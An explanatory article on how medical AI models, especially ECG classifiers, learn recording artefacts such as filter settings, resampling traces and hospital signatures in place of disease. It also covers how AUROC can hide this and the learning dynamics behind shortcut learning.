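# How medical AI models learn dataset artefacts instead of disease, and how to test for it

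## What is a dataset shortcut in medical AI?

A dataset shortcut is a pattern in a model's training data that predicts the diagnosis but isn't part of the disease. Medical records carry traces of the equipment, settings and software that produced them. If one hospital supplies most of the sick patients in a training set, a model can score well by recognising that hospital's records, and may learn little about the illness. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) showed that COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays relied partly on markings that differed between the image collections behind them. Shortcuts can also occur in pathology slides, skin photographs, lung sounds and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity as voltages over time.

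### How a diagnostic network learns, and how researchers score it

Most of these models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The input is the record, represented as numbers. A typical ten-second ECG has twelve leads (electrical views of the heart), each sampled 500 times a second, which gives 60,000 numbers. The output is a score between 0 and 1, which developers read as the probability that the patient has the condition.

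Training needs examples with labels. A label is the recorded answer, such as "heart attack" or "no heart attack", and often comes from a doctor's report. The network scores some examples, and a loss function, usually cross-entropy, turns its errors into a single number. For a patient who has the condition, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the network's score; for a patient who doesn't, it is −ln(1 − p). If the patient has the condition, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends only on the label and the score, so anything in the record that helps bring the score closer to the label will lower it, whether or not it has anything to do with the heart.

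Developers hold back some records to test whether the trained network works on new patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. In two of the systems, they assigned 70% of patients to training, 10% to tuning (choosing settings) and 20% to testing. They reserved all the pneumonia data from the third system for a separate test.

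Papers usually report a model's AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The model gives each patient a score, and every patient above a chosen threshold counts as positive. The true-positive rate is the share of sick patients above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients above it. Moving the threshold from high to low traces a curve of one rate against the other. The area under that curve is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

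How to interpret an AUROC depends on where the test records came from. An internal test uses held-out records from the same sources as the training data, while external validation uses records from a hospital or dataset that played no part in training. According to the 2023 article *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, internal tests check reproducibility and overfitting, and external validation checks whether the model's performance carries over to other settings. One good external result doesn't show that it will carry over everywhere, according to the article, because the next hospital may differ again.

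### Artefacts, signatures and shortcuts

An artefact is a feature of a record that comes from how the record was acquired, processed or stored, not from the patient's disease. On an ECG, it might be the ripple left by mains electricity, or the slight smoothing from a filter that removes the ripple. Equipment tends to leave several artefacts at once. Together they make up a site signature, which can identify the record's hospital, device or dataset.

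In pathology, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, described "site-specific" signatures in digital images of tumour tissue. They attributed these signatures to how each institution preserves its tissue, the recipe and timing of its stains, scanner calibration and image compression, but also to real differences between the patients each centre treats. It's better to keep the patient differences separate from the technical ones, because a model that picks up a hospital's older population has learned something about patients, unlike one that picks up the colour balance of its scanner.

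An artefact or signature becomes a problem only when it is associated with the diagnosis. Label-source coupling is the association between diagnosis and dataset of origin. It is complete when all patients with the disease come from one source and all controls, the people without it, come from another. It is partial when hospitals differ in the proportion of their patients who have the disease. Coupling can arise without anyone making a mistake. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) points out that most large medical datasets are by-products of routine care, and that even wards within one hospital see different mixes of disease and use different hardware and settings.

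A shortcut is a feature that a model uses and that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. An artefact in the data is a shortcut only if the model uses it. Shortcuts can also be real features of the scene, such as the surrounding grass that a network uses to recognise cows.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which also uses the cow example, groups failures from image recognition, language processing and game-playing under the name "shortcut learning". Its simplest demonstration is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because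 it had learned position. At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More pictures with the same layout would not have helped to distinguish these rules.

Geirhos and colleagues list older names for shortcut learning and related phenomena, among them dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner. Gene-expression researchers use the term batch effects for differences between groups of measurements that come from the processing date, the laboratory or the chemicals rather than from biology. If a laboratory runs all its tumour samples one week and all its healthy samples the next, a difference between the weeks looks exactly like a difference between tumour and healthy tissue. Ong Ly and colleagues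 explicitly compare batch effects to the problem in medical AI. They say that molecular biologists have methods for reducing batch effects, but that the wider field of AI has hardly explored such methods.

### When an artefact does harm

An artefact lowers a model's performance at a new hospital only if the model can detect it in the record, the artefact predicts the label in the training data, and that link is absent or different at the new hospital.

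Suppose a hospital records emergency patients on one make of ECG machine and clinic visitors on another, and most of its heart attacks are among the emergency patients. A network trained on these traces could learn a shortcut, which is to predict heart attacks partly from the make of machine. This can only happen if the two makes produce distinguishable traces, and it would not improve predictions if the hospital used both makes evenly across departments. Testing the model at a new hospital may not expose the shortcut, because the score will stay high if that hospital uses the same machines for the same departments. The model would probably still overestimate the risk for emergency patients with healthy hearts, and its score could fall as soon as the hospital replaced its equipment.

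Checking whether an artefact is linked to the label is often easy because it requires only metadata. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* (2025) tried to predict heart attacks from only the ECG machine's brand, software version, location and cart number. This kind of check can miss artefacts that nobody recorded, and it doesn't show whether a network can detect the machine from the ECG trace.

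### Two things people mean by "memorisation"

Critics often say that such a model has memorised its training data. That could mean that it has stored details of individual records, so it gives the right answer for a patient whose trace was in the training data. It could also mean that it has stored features that distinguish a whole dataset, such as the filter used on every trace from one hospital. These two kinds of memorisation behave very differently under testing.

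Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, used everyday photographs to show the difference between memorising images and learning a pattern that identifies a dataset. They drew three sets of images at random from one large collection and trained a network to identify which set each image came from. The random split left no pattern to distinguish the sets, so the network could succeed only by memorising individual images. With up to 10,000 images per set, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images but only about 33% on held-out images, the rate expected from guessing among three options. When they instead used three collections that different groups had assembled in different ways, the network identified the right collection for 84.7% of held-out images.

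Photographs from the web differ in subject matter as well as in file handling, so the 84.7% figure does not estimate how strongly artefacts mark medical records. Researchers have since run the same kind of test on medical data, including 15 public collections of brain MRI scans, according to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026). The contrast between the two experiments does carry over, including the effect of adding more data. At 100,000 images per set, the network could no longer memorise the randomly divided images, and training failed. With the real collections, more images helped. In the simplest version of the experiment, held-out accuracy rose from 43.2% with 10,000 images per collection to 76.8% with a million. So gathering more records from the same sources makes it harder to memorise individual records and easier to learn the marks of a dataset. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*,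 an October 2026 review, similarly warns that a large clinical dataset can preserve its artefacts and that a more capable model may exploit them more efficiently.

Ordinary held-out testing catches overfitting but misses shortcuts. A random split sends some of each hospital's patients to the training set and some to the test set. An oddity in one training patient's trace won't recur among the test patients, so a network that depends on such oddities scores worse on the test set. But hospital A's filter is on every test record from hospital A, and its test patients are about as likely to be sick as its training patients were, so a network that relies on the filter still scores well. Cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part through the whole dataset, also misses the shortcut because, as Ong Ly and colleagues explain, the bias is spread equally over all the parts.

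An internal test set can reliably detect memorisation of single records only if no patient appears in both the training and test sets. *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs* (2026) describes a public dataset with no patient identifiers, so X-rays of the same person may have ended up in both sets. The fractured and unfractured images may also have differed in cropping, borders and quality. A high internal score could therefore reflect memorised patients, these image differences, or both.

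### A worked example with two hospitals

Hospital A has 400 positives among 1,000 patients, and Hospital B has 50 among 1,000. A model given only the hospital each record came from would give every patient at A the same high score and every patient at B the same low one.

Calling the patients at A positive catches 400 of the 450 sick patients, a true-positive rate of 0.889, but also flags 600 of the 1,550 healthy ones, a false-positive rate of 0.387. A model with two possible scores has only one useful threshold, as Muschelli (2019) notes in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, so its ROC curve is two straight lines that meet at a point. The area under it is (1 + 0.889 − 0.387)/2 = 0.75.

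Counting pairs gives the same answer and shows where it comes from. There are 450 × 1,550 = 697,500 ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one:

| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Sick patient's score is | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 380,000 | higher | 380,000 |
| A | A | 240,000 | tied | 120,000 |
| B | B | 47,500 | tied | 23,750 |
| B | A | 30,000 | lower | 0 |

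The credit adds up to 523,750, or 0.75 of the total. All of the performance above chance comes from pairs that span the two hospitals. Within each hospital, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, so the model would not help a doctor at either one.

The model's score depends on how closely disease is tied to hospital. If both hospitals had the same share of sick patients, the model would get 0.5 on the pooled data as well. If A had all the sick patients and B all the healthy ones, it would get 1.0. At two new hospitals with the same equipment but the opposite pattern of disease, its score would fall from 0.75 to 0.25, worse than guessing. Researchers often favour AUROC because it doesn't depend on the overall share of sick patients, but it does depend on how those patients are distributed across the sources.

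Real numbers can be more extreme than these. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both places reached 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images. A network that uses the hospital as a clue would produce that sort of gap. However, some of the gap could arise because Mount Sinai's pneumonias were more advanced or the NIH's negative cases were healthier, which would make comparisons across the two hospitals easier even for a network that used only the lungs.

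## How do filters and equipment mark a recording?

Before an ECG reaches a training set, it is amplified, passed through several filters, converted to numbers and often reformatted. Almost every step leaves a mark on the recording. Some of these marks look like disease, while others are far too small for a doctor to see.

One heartbeat on an ECG starts with a small bump called the P wave. A tall, sharp spike called the QRS complex follows when the main pumping chambers activate, then a flat stretch called the ST segment and a broad hump called the T wave. Filters work on frequencies, and the trace can be treated as a sum of sine waves, with slow ones for rounded shapes and fast ones for sharp shapes. *What do you think when you see ST elevation or ST depression*, on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, puts the T wave at 1 to 7 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) and the QRS at 10 to 50 Hz. Breathing appears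 at 0.12 to 0.5 Hz, muscle activity at 5 to 50 Hz and mains electricity at 50 or 60 Hz, depending on the country. Muscle noise overlaps in frequency with the QRS, so a filter that removes the noise also damages the QRS.

### Electrodes and amplifier

The electrodes pick up roughly a millivolt (mV), and their placement affects the shape of the trace. *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007) describes the common mistake of putting the first two chest electrodes too high. Each rib space of error lowers the first upward wave in those leads by about 0.1 mV, which can look like an old heart attack. If a department habitually makes this mistake, all its recordings will show the same change. A doctor can see the odd shape but may not be able to tell whether it comes from the patient or the electrodes.

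The recorder's amplifier adds faint noise to the ECG. The *PTB Diagnostic ECG Database* lists 3 microvolts (0.003 mV) of noise for its recorder. Standard ECG paper shows 1 mV as 10 mm, so this noise would be 0.03 mm tall, too small to see. A computer can still estimate it from thousands of samples.

### The high-pass filter

Breathing and movement make an ECG's baseline drift. A high-pass filter reduces this drift by weakening frequencies below its cut-off. The traditional cut-off for diagnostic ECGs is 0.05 Hz, but 0.5 Hz was once common in bedside monitors because it gives a steadier line.

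The higher setting, 0.5 Hz, can distort the ST segment. A simple high-pass filter subtracts a running average of the recent signal. Just after a QRS spike, that average is still raised, so subtracting it lowers the ST segment. The drop is roughly 2π × the cut-off × the area under the spike. A triangular spike 1 mV tall and 0.08 seconds wide has an area of 0.04 mV-seconds, so a 0.5 Hz filter lowers the start of the ST segment by about 0.12 mV, or just over 1 mm on paper. A 0.05 Hz filter lowers it by about a tenth as much.

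Doctors look for a raised or lowered ST segment when they suspect a heart attack. The distortion in patients follows the same pattern as the calculation. In *High-Bandpass Filters in Electrocardiography*, leads with a mainly upward spike showed a lowered ST segment, and leads with a mainly downward spike showed a raised one. In a case on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, a monitor showed the patient's ST segment lowered by about 30% of the height of the spike, while a full ECG recorded at the same time showed about 10%.

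Kligfield and colleagues explain that a digital filter can avoid distorting the ST segment by running over a stored recording twice, once forwards and once backwards. Two machines with the same 0.5 Hz cut-off can therefore produce different ST segments.

### The low-pass filter and the shape of the QRS

A low-pass filter weakens frequencies above its cut-off, which reduces muscle noise but also rounds off the QRS complex. The recommended cut-off for adults is at least 150 Hz, yet *Epsilon wave in 12 lead electrocardiogram* describes 40 Hz as the routine setting, because the trace looks cleaner. Home devices vary even more, with upper limits from 25 to 1,000 Hz among the 26 devices in *Electrocardiogram Devices for Home Use* that stated their frequency range.

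The table shows how much of a sine wave's height remains after it passes through a second-order Butterworth filter, a common design. The filter's gain is 1/√(1 + (f/c)⁴), where f is the wave's frequency and c is the cut-off.

| Frequency of the wave | 25 Hz cut-off | 100 Hz cut-off | 150 Hz cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 Hz | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 Hz | 71% | 100% | 100% |
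| 50 Hz | 24% | 97% | 99% |
| 100 Hz | 6% | 71% | 91% |

The T wave stays almost unchanged at every setting, but the QRS loses height, and sharper spikes lose more. For example, a bell-shaped spike might be 1 mV tall and 24 milliseconds wide at half its height. A 25 Hz filter with a bell-shaped response would reduce it to 0.89 mV and widen it to 27 milliseconds, while a 100 Hz filter of the same type would leave it at 0.99 mV. The 25 Hz filter would reduce a spike of the same height but half the width to 0.69 mV.

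These changes can look like a medical difference. Doctors use the height of the QRS to look for thickened heart muscle, and an unusually small QRS can point to fluid around the heart. If one hospital filters at 25 Hz and another at 150 Hz, the first hospital's patients will seem to have smaller, smoother QRS complexes even if their hearts are the same.

In *Inappropriate surface ECG signal filtering significantly reduces physicians' ability*, Zhao, Smisek and Curila (2026) filtered the same ECGs in several ways, so differences between patients could not explain the results. The 53 patients were candidates for a pacemaker that coordinates the heart's two sides. Their unfiltered ECGs had 196 notches and similar marks in the QRS, which help doctors recognise a conduction fault called left bundle branch block. A 25 Hz filter left 153 of these marks and blurred many of the notches. Three doctors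 and a computer program then missed the fault in about a third to a half of cases. With a 60 Hz cut-off, the doctors did about as well as on the unfiltered ECGs, but the program needed 150 Hz, so a filter setting that is harmless for a human reader can still affect software.

A trained reader can see heavy filtering, but mostly can't see the difference between a 100 Hz and a 150 Hz cut-off. *Ultra-High-Frequency ECG in Cardiac Pacing and Cardiac Resynchronization Therapy* describes an early analysis of 25 people in which frequencies above 90 Hz contributed less than 2% of the QRS height. For a 1 mV spike, that is under 0.2 mm on a paper trace.

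### The notch filter

Mains electricity adds a fine, regular ripple to an ECG, and doctors can easily see it. A notch filter removes the ripple by cutting out a narrow band of frequencies around 50 or 60 Hz. The filter in *A wavelet-based VCG QRS loop boundaries and isoelectric coordinates detector* is 0.17 Hz wide and weakens the signal there more than a thousandfold, with negligible effect on the rest of the ECG.

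The filter leaves a gap in the record's frequencies. In a ten-second record, frequencies can be distinguished if they are about 0.1 Hz apart, so the gap affects only about two of the 2,500 frequency components between 0 and 250 Hz. A doctor would not notice it, but a program could, and the gap's position would show whether the machine was set for 50 Hz mains, as in Germany, or 60 Hz, as in Brazil.

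### Sampling and resampling

The machine then measures the voltage at regular intervals. These samples can represent frequencies only up to half the sampling rate, called the Nyquist limit. Anything faster appears as a false, slower wave unless a filter removes it before sampling. At 500 samples a second, interference at 300 Hz would appear at 200 Hz.

Sampling rates differ between datasets. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. The training data came from two Brazilian collections sampled at 400 Hz and a German one sampled at 500 Hz. Most networks need inputs in a single format, so developers usually convert all recordings to one rate.

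A record sampled at 400 Hz contains no frequencies above 200 Hz. Resampling it to 500 Hz raises that limit to 250 Hz, but with a good resampling method, the band from 200 to 250 Hz stays almost empty. A record made at 500 Hz usually has at least some amplifier noise in that band, though a strong low-pass filter in the machine would remove most of it.

Simpler resampling methods leave another trace. *Detecting Chagas Disease from the ECG with Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Haidamous, Hempel and colleagues, 2025) used linear interpolation, which draws straight lines between the old samples and reads new values off them. Going from 400 to 500 Hz, the new samples fall at positions 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4 on the old scale. Every fifth value is an original sample, and the four in between are weighted averages of two neighbours. Averaging cancels some of the noise. If the noise in neighbouring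 samples is independent, the four averages keep 82%, 72%, 72% and 82% of it. The noise level therefore rises and falls 100 times a second, which doesn't happen in a record made at 500 Hz. Linear interpolation also puts faint mirror images of the 150 to 200 Hz content into the band above 200 Hz, so that band isn't completely empty.

Developers often filter the records again, which hides some of these traces. Haidamous and colleagues kept only 1 to 30 Hz, and a filter like theirs weakens a 200 Hz component by a factor of at least a few hundred. It can't restore what a hospital's 25 Hz filter has already removed from the QRS, though, because much of that loss is within the 1 to 30 Hz band. In *Domain-Adversarial Pretrained Encoder for ECG-Based Chagas Disease Screening*, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2025) reported that their model still overfitted quickly after common filtering and resampling.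 They suspected hidden differences in hardware or electrode placement but didn't trace the cause.

### Rounding, compression and padding

The converter also rounds each voltage to the nearest available step. The PTB database uses 16 bits, or 65,536 levels, over a range of ±16.384 mV, so each step is 0.5 μV. *ECGAN* (2023) used recordings with 12 bits, or 4,096 levels, over ±10 mV, so each step is about 4.9 μV. Even the coarser step would be only 0.05 mm tall on paper, but a program can find the step size by listing the distinct values in the file.

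The coarser recordings came from the *BIDMC Congestive Heart Failure Database*, in which all 15 patients have severe heart failure. If a developer added healthy people from the PTB database and kept the values as stored, the step size would separate sick from healthy perfectly.

Changing the converter can affect a diagnosis. *New System for Digital to Analog Transformation and Reconstruction of 12-Lead ECGs* turned stored ECGs back into voltages and recorded them again. For one patient, a diagnostic program rated the shape of the original ECG normal but reported abnormal recovery of the heart muscle from the new recording.

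Storage systems may then compress the file. Compression can shrink an ECG file to an eighth of its size with an overall error of about 2%, according to Kligfield and colleagues, but it alters the sharp QRS more than the smoother waves. At least one method stores the QRS at 500 samples a second and everything else at a lower rate, so it loses fine detail between beats, which few doctors would notice on a printout.

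Recordings shorter than a network's input length need padding. In the Brazilian collection *CODE-15%*, seven-second records have 648 zeros added to each end. The zeros appear as flat lines when a record is plotted, and Reyna and colleagues removed them before their contest.

Padding can also leave a less obvious trace by changing the height of the heartbeats. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) pads short records with zeros to ten seconds, then rescales each one to the same variance, the average squared distance from the mean. After padding, 30% of the samples in a seven-second record would be zeros, which add almost nothing to the variance, so rescaling would make its heartbeats about 1/√0.7, or 1.2, times as tall as those in a full-length record. Cutting off the zeros afterwards would not remove the extra height.

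### Printing and scanning

Printing an ECG adds a grid, labels and a page layout. A typical printout shows most leads for only 2.5 seconds each, in consecutive blocks. *A comparison of artificial intelligence–enhanced electrocardiography approaches* found that networks trained on ten seconds of all leads at once did worse on ECGs in this format. Many machines also print the filter setting in the margin, where an image-reading network could detect it.

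Scanning a paper ECG in effect samples the signal a second time. Standard paper moves at 25 mm a second, so a scan at 200 dots per inch captures about 197 points per second of ECG and can't capture frequencies above roughly 98 Hz. This hides most of the traces left by the original sampling and rounding, but not the smoothing from a 25 Hz filter.

Hasan, Hossain and Rahman (2025) trained models on ECG printouts to recognise normal heartbeats, abnormal heartbeats, heart attacks and a history of heart attack. They reported an accuracy of up to 99.29%. The European Society of Cardiology's *ECG Analysis to Predict Cardiovascular Diseases*, a commentary that does not necessarily reflect the society's views, questions whether that figure is real. It reports that the raw data showed a low-pass filter setting of 100 Hz in the 2020 dataset, compared with 25 Hz in earlier datasets. The leads were also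 arranged differently on the page.

They suggested that these differences could explain why the models separated current from past heart attacks so well. The two groups were not clearly distinct medically, because several patients in each had the ST changes of an acute attack. The explanation is plausible, because a 25 Hz filter removes about three-quarters of a 50 Hz wave, while a 100 Hz filter removes almost none of it.

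But it hasn't been shown that the filter settings contributed to the high score. They could have helped the models only if they were unevenly divided among the diagnoses, and the commentary doesn't report how they were divided. It also doesn't describe any experiment that equalised the filters and retrained the models. It offers a simpler explanation for part of the high score, which is that many of the cases were easy. Most of the heart attack patients had obvious signs on their ECGs, and most of the "abnormal heartbeat" group had fast rhythms.

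*ECG Images dataset of Cardiac and COVID-19 Patients* (Khan, Hussain and Malik, 2021), a public collection with the same four categories plus COVID-19, shows how diagnosis and recording conditions can become linked. Its heart attack ECGs came from a cardiac care unit, those of recovered patients from an outpatient department, and the normal ones from patients' attendants and visitors. All the machines were from the same product series, but staff can usually change the filter on an ECG machine, and Khan and colleagues don't report the settings. It is unclear from the commentary whether Hasan and colleagues used this collection.

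### Similar marks in other medical data

Chest X-rays often show a metal L or R that staff place beside the patient to mark the side. The letter's style and position vary between hospitals. Contrast processing leaves marks that are harder to see. If software stretches 200 shades of grey over a scale of 256, at least 56 shades never appear in the image, like the values between an ECG converter's steps. Older collections may contain scanned film, which shows the film's grain and borders and the scanner's limited brightness range.

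Pathology laboratories stain thin slices of tissue, usually purple and pink, so that cells stand out. Pathologists can see the differences in shade that staining and scanning cause, and learn to ignore them. They are less likely to notice the effects of image compression. The common JPEG format divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and rounds off the fine detail in each one, in a pattern that depends on the software and its quality setting.

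Skin photographs may show a ruler, ink from a surgeon's pen or the dark circular edge of a magnifying lens. Doctors tend to add rulers and ink when a spot worries them, so these marks can be linked to the diagnosis even within one clinic.

In lung sound recordings, the microphone or electronic stethoscope strengthens some pitches and weakens others, which gives every recording from that device a similar tone. The room adds background noise. As with ECGs, a recording can only capture frequencies up to half the sampling rate, so a device that takes 4,000 samples a second records nothing above 2,000 Hz. Converting the file to a higher rate leaves the upper range nearly empty. Devices also leave recognisable traces in photoacoustic imaging, which builds pictures from the sound tissue gives off when a laser pulse hits it.

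## Why does training favour the artefact?

In many training sets, relying on the artefact is the best way to predict the labels, so a model that does this has solved its training problem correctly. But networks can also rely on an artefact when the signs of disease alone would have been enough for a perfect score, and this needs a different explanation.

### When the artefact is the right answer

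Suppose half the patients in a training set are sick. The label y is +1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one. Each record has an artefact a, also +1 or −1, which agrees with the label 95% of the time. It also has a disease feature d, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0.3y and standard deviation 1. Sick patients therefore have higher values of d on average, but the two groups overlap heavily. Among patients with the same label, a and d are independent.

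A simple model multiplies each feature by an adjustable weight and adds the results: f = w₁a + w₂d. If f stands for the log-odds of disease, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−yf))

The product yf is the margin. It is positive when the model is right, and the loss shrinks towards zero as the margin grows.

Gradient descent changes each weight according to the slope of the loss. For one record, the slope is −ya/(1 + e^(yf)) for the artefact's weight and −yd/(1 + e^(yf)) for the disease feature's weight. The factor 1/(1 + e^(yf)) is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer, so records that the model already gets right with confidence barely change either weight.

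With both weights at zero, this factor is 0.5 for every record. The average of ya is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the average of yd is 0.3. The size of the gradient is therefore 0.45 for the artefact and 0.15 for the disease feature, so the artefact's weight initially grows three times as fast.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a general version of this comparison. If the artefact agrees with the label in a share α of records, it dominates when its strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the disease feature, where strength is the size of the numbers that represent a feature. For example, an artefact that agrees with the label in 80% of records dominates if it is more than 1.67 times as strong as the disease feature. In experiments on synthetic data, the behaviour of a linear model changed at the boundary given by this rule.

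Later training doesn't reverse the artefact's early lead in this example, because the best possible weights also favour the artefact. By Bayes' rule, the true log-odds are 2.94 times the artefact plus 0.6 times the disease feature, where 2.94 is ln(0.95/0.05). The disease feature outweighs the artefact only when it has the opposite sign and a magnitude above 4.9, which happens in fewer than one in 100,000 patients.

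| Features in the model | Average loss in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy where the artefact is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 50% | 50% |
| Disease feature | 0.650 | 62% | 62% |
| Artefact | 0.199 | 95% | 50% |
| Both | 0.190 | 95% | 50% |

The model with both features has the lowest loss, but it does no better than chance at a hospital where the artefact is random. A model using only the disease feature would have reached 62% there. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression models, in which relying on a spurious feature can improve predictions on data like the training data.

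How often this explanation applies in medicine probably depends on where the labels come from. If the label comes from a blood test, the heartbeat recorded in an ECG often isn't enough to determine it, so an artefact can add information. If a doctor made the label by reading the same ECG, the trace should contain nearly everything needed, and it is harder to explain why a model would learn a shortcut.

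### When the disease feature would have been enough

Networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between two classes needs. In one of their synthetic datasets, each record had 50 features, any one of which could predict the label perfectly. The first feature separated the classes with one cut-off, while each of the other 49 arranged them in five alternating bands, which took four cut-offs to separate.

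They then shuffled features between test records to see which ones the networks used. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing, while shuffling all 49 others made no difference. They found the same pattern with images that showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or a truck. Four standard networks scored 100% using only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% from the vehicles alone.

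In a harder version, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each complicated feature always did. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data, when 100% was possible. So simplicity bias can lower a model's score even when the test data come from the same hospital as the training data.

Shah and colleagues proved their result for a small network on one synthetic task. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations used partly synthetic data because the field had no general definition of a "feature". They supplied one and showed that simplicity bias occurs in networks with one hidden layer. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a case where the real signal lies in how two inputs combine, and proves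 that a simpler spurious feature competes with that signal and eventually suppresses it.

Many recording artefacts are probably simple in this sense. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes an earlier experiment by Jo and Bengio, in which applying a frequency filter to the training images sharply reduced test performance. They concluded that convolutional networks, which are commonly used for both images and ECGs, depend too heavily on surface statistics. A hospital's ECG filter changes the same sort of statistics.

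Simplicity bias explains why the network learns the artefact first, but not why it fails to learn the disease afterwards. The gradient formula suggests that learning the artefact shrinks the gradient for the disease feature. In the worked example, as the artefact's weight grows to 2.94, the average probability given to the wrong answer falls from 0.5 to 0.095, and the disease feature's gradient falls from 0.15 to 0.029. If label-source coupling were complete, the artefact's weight could keep growing, and the disease feature's gradient would shrink towards zero.

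*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect, in which common features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens when two features overlap and differ in strength. The proof assumes a network so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model.

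Their simplest demonstration used points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. They then shifted the points slightly, just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, and the network used only the horizontal position. Neither longer training nor the usual ways of limiting overfitting changed this.

Pezeshki and colleagues also trained networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with colours that agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7%, against 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. This is weaker evidence for starvation than it appears, because a quarter of the labels were wrong. The digit's shape could therefore predict at most 75% of them, which made colour the better predictor in training. Following the colour was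 the best strategy on the training data, but it would score only 10% on the test.

Their experiment on hair colour in celebrity photographs is more convincing, because the hair is usually visible. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. The network reached 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% on its worst group. A penalty on very large outputs raised worst-group accuracy to 83.2%, so ordinary training had left useful information in the photographs unused.

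*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that even a linear model can rely on a shortcut when it also has a disease feature that predicts the label perfectly. Each of 1,000 synthetic records had one feature that always equalled the label, a shortcut ten times as large that matched the label 90% of the time, and 298 values of random noise. The trained model scored 100% on the training data but below 40% on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

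They traced this to the margins that cross-entropy favours. When a linear model can fit every training label, gradient descent on this loss gradually approaches the max-margin solution, apart from overall scale. That solution has the smallest sum of squared weights of any that gives every record a margin of at least 1.

A larger example shows why this solution can favour the shortcut. Suppose 1,000 records have a disease feature equal to the label, an artefact ten times as large that is wrong for 20 of them, and 10,000 noise values with a standard deviation of 1. Using only the disease feature requires a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. Using only the artefact requires a weight of 0.1, so the sum is 0.01, but this gives 980 records a margin of 1 and the other 20 a margin of −1.

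The noise can make up the missing 2 for each exception. Every record has a nearly unique noise pattern, so tiny weights spread over the 10,000 values can correct one record with little effect on the rest. This adds about 4/10,000 = 0.0004 per exception. The total is 0.01 + 20 × 0.0004 = 0.018, far below 1, so the max-margin solution relies on the artefact and noise even though the disease feature is perfect. Puli and colleagues proved that a model uses only the disease feature if it has fewer weights than records and must give every record the same margin.

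The factor of ten in these examples makes the artefact easier to use but no more predictive. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input, from its predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label. They varied the two separately in synthetic data and compared each network with the statistically best classifier, so that relying on a shortcut only as much as that classifier did would not count as bias.

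Networks relied too heavily on a shortcut when it was 64 times as large as the main feature, even though the shortcut was right 85% of the time and the main feature 90%. Deeper networks had a stronger bias towards the shortcut. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network relied too much on the larger shape, even when the smaller one predicted the label better.

They also used Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear against water and landbirds against land. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds photographed against the less common background for their type.

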